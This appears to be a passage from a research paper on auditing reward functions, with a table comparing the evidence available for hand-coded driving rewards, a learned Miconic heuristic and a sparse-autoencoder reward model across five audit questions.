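Since the learning program can return several heuristics of equal complexity, the proof must cover the exact formula that the planner will use. If another run produces a different formula, the audit has to start again. This takes little work for a formula with four terms, but a retrained reward model may need new feature descriptions, a new search for biases and new training runs.

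The table below applies the five questions to the published driving rewards, the learned Miconic heuristic, and SARM, the reward model built on a sparse autoencoder. Each cell states what evidence an auditor needs and whether it exists.

| Question | Hand-coded driving reward | Learned Miconic heuristic | Sparse-autoencoder reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does each feature match its name? | Worked examples for each definition and tests of the sensors. Partial: Knox and colleagues examined definitions, not sensors. | A formal definition of each feature and an accurate domain description. The definitions exist; a real lift would need its own check. | Predictions of each feature's activity on new texts from its description alone. Not reported. |
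| Do the weights express the intended trade-offs? | Comparisons of drives and a tolerable crash rate. Exists: seven of nine rewards fail the first check, and all nine tolerate too many crashes. | A check that some useful move always lowers the total. Exists, as part of a hand proof. | Comparisons with people's trade-offs, including risky ones. Partial: benchmark scores and a few weights with plausible signs. |
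| Does anything outside the named features affect the score? | The full code and task description, and a list of outcomes that matter. Often incomplete: one of ten papers gave the full description. | The formula. Exists, and nothing else affects the score. | The share of each score that comes from well-described features, and edits that change one property at a time. Not reported. |
| Does it hold where nobody trained or tested it? | A search for unusual situations. Exists for simulated examples, not for the nine published rewards. | A proof for every instance. Exists, by hand, for the formal domain. | Tests on new kinds of prompts and users, or a bound with a stated source of inputs. Partial: benchmark tests, no bound. |
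| What does a policy optimised against it do? | Training with several algorithms and a separate measure of success. Partial: designers often used the training results to tune the reward. | A proof that greedy search reaches the goal. Exists, by hand. | Policies trained against the reward, with people judging the results. Missing for the edited reward, which nobody used to train a policy. |
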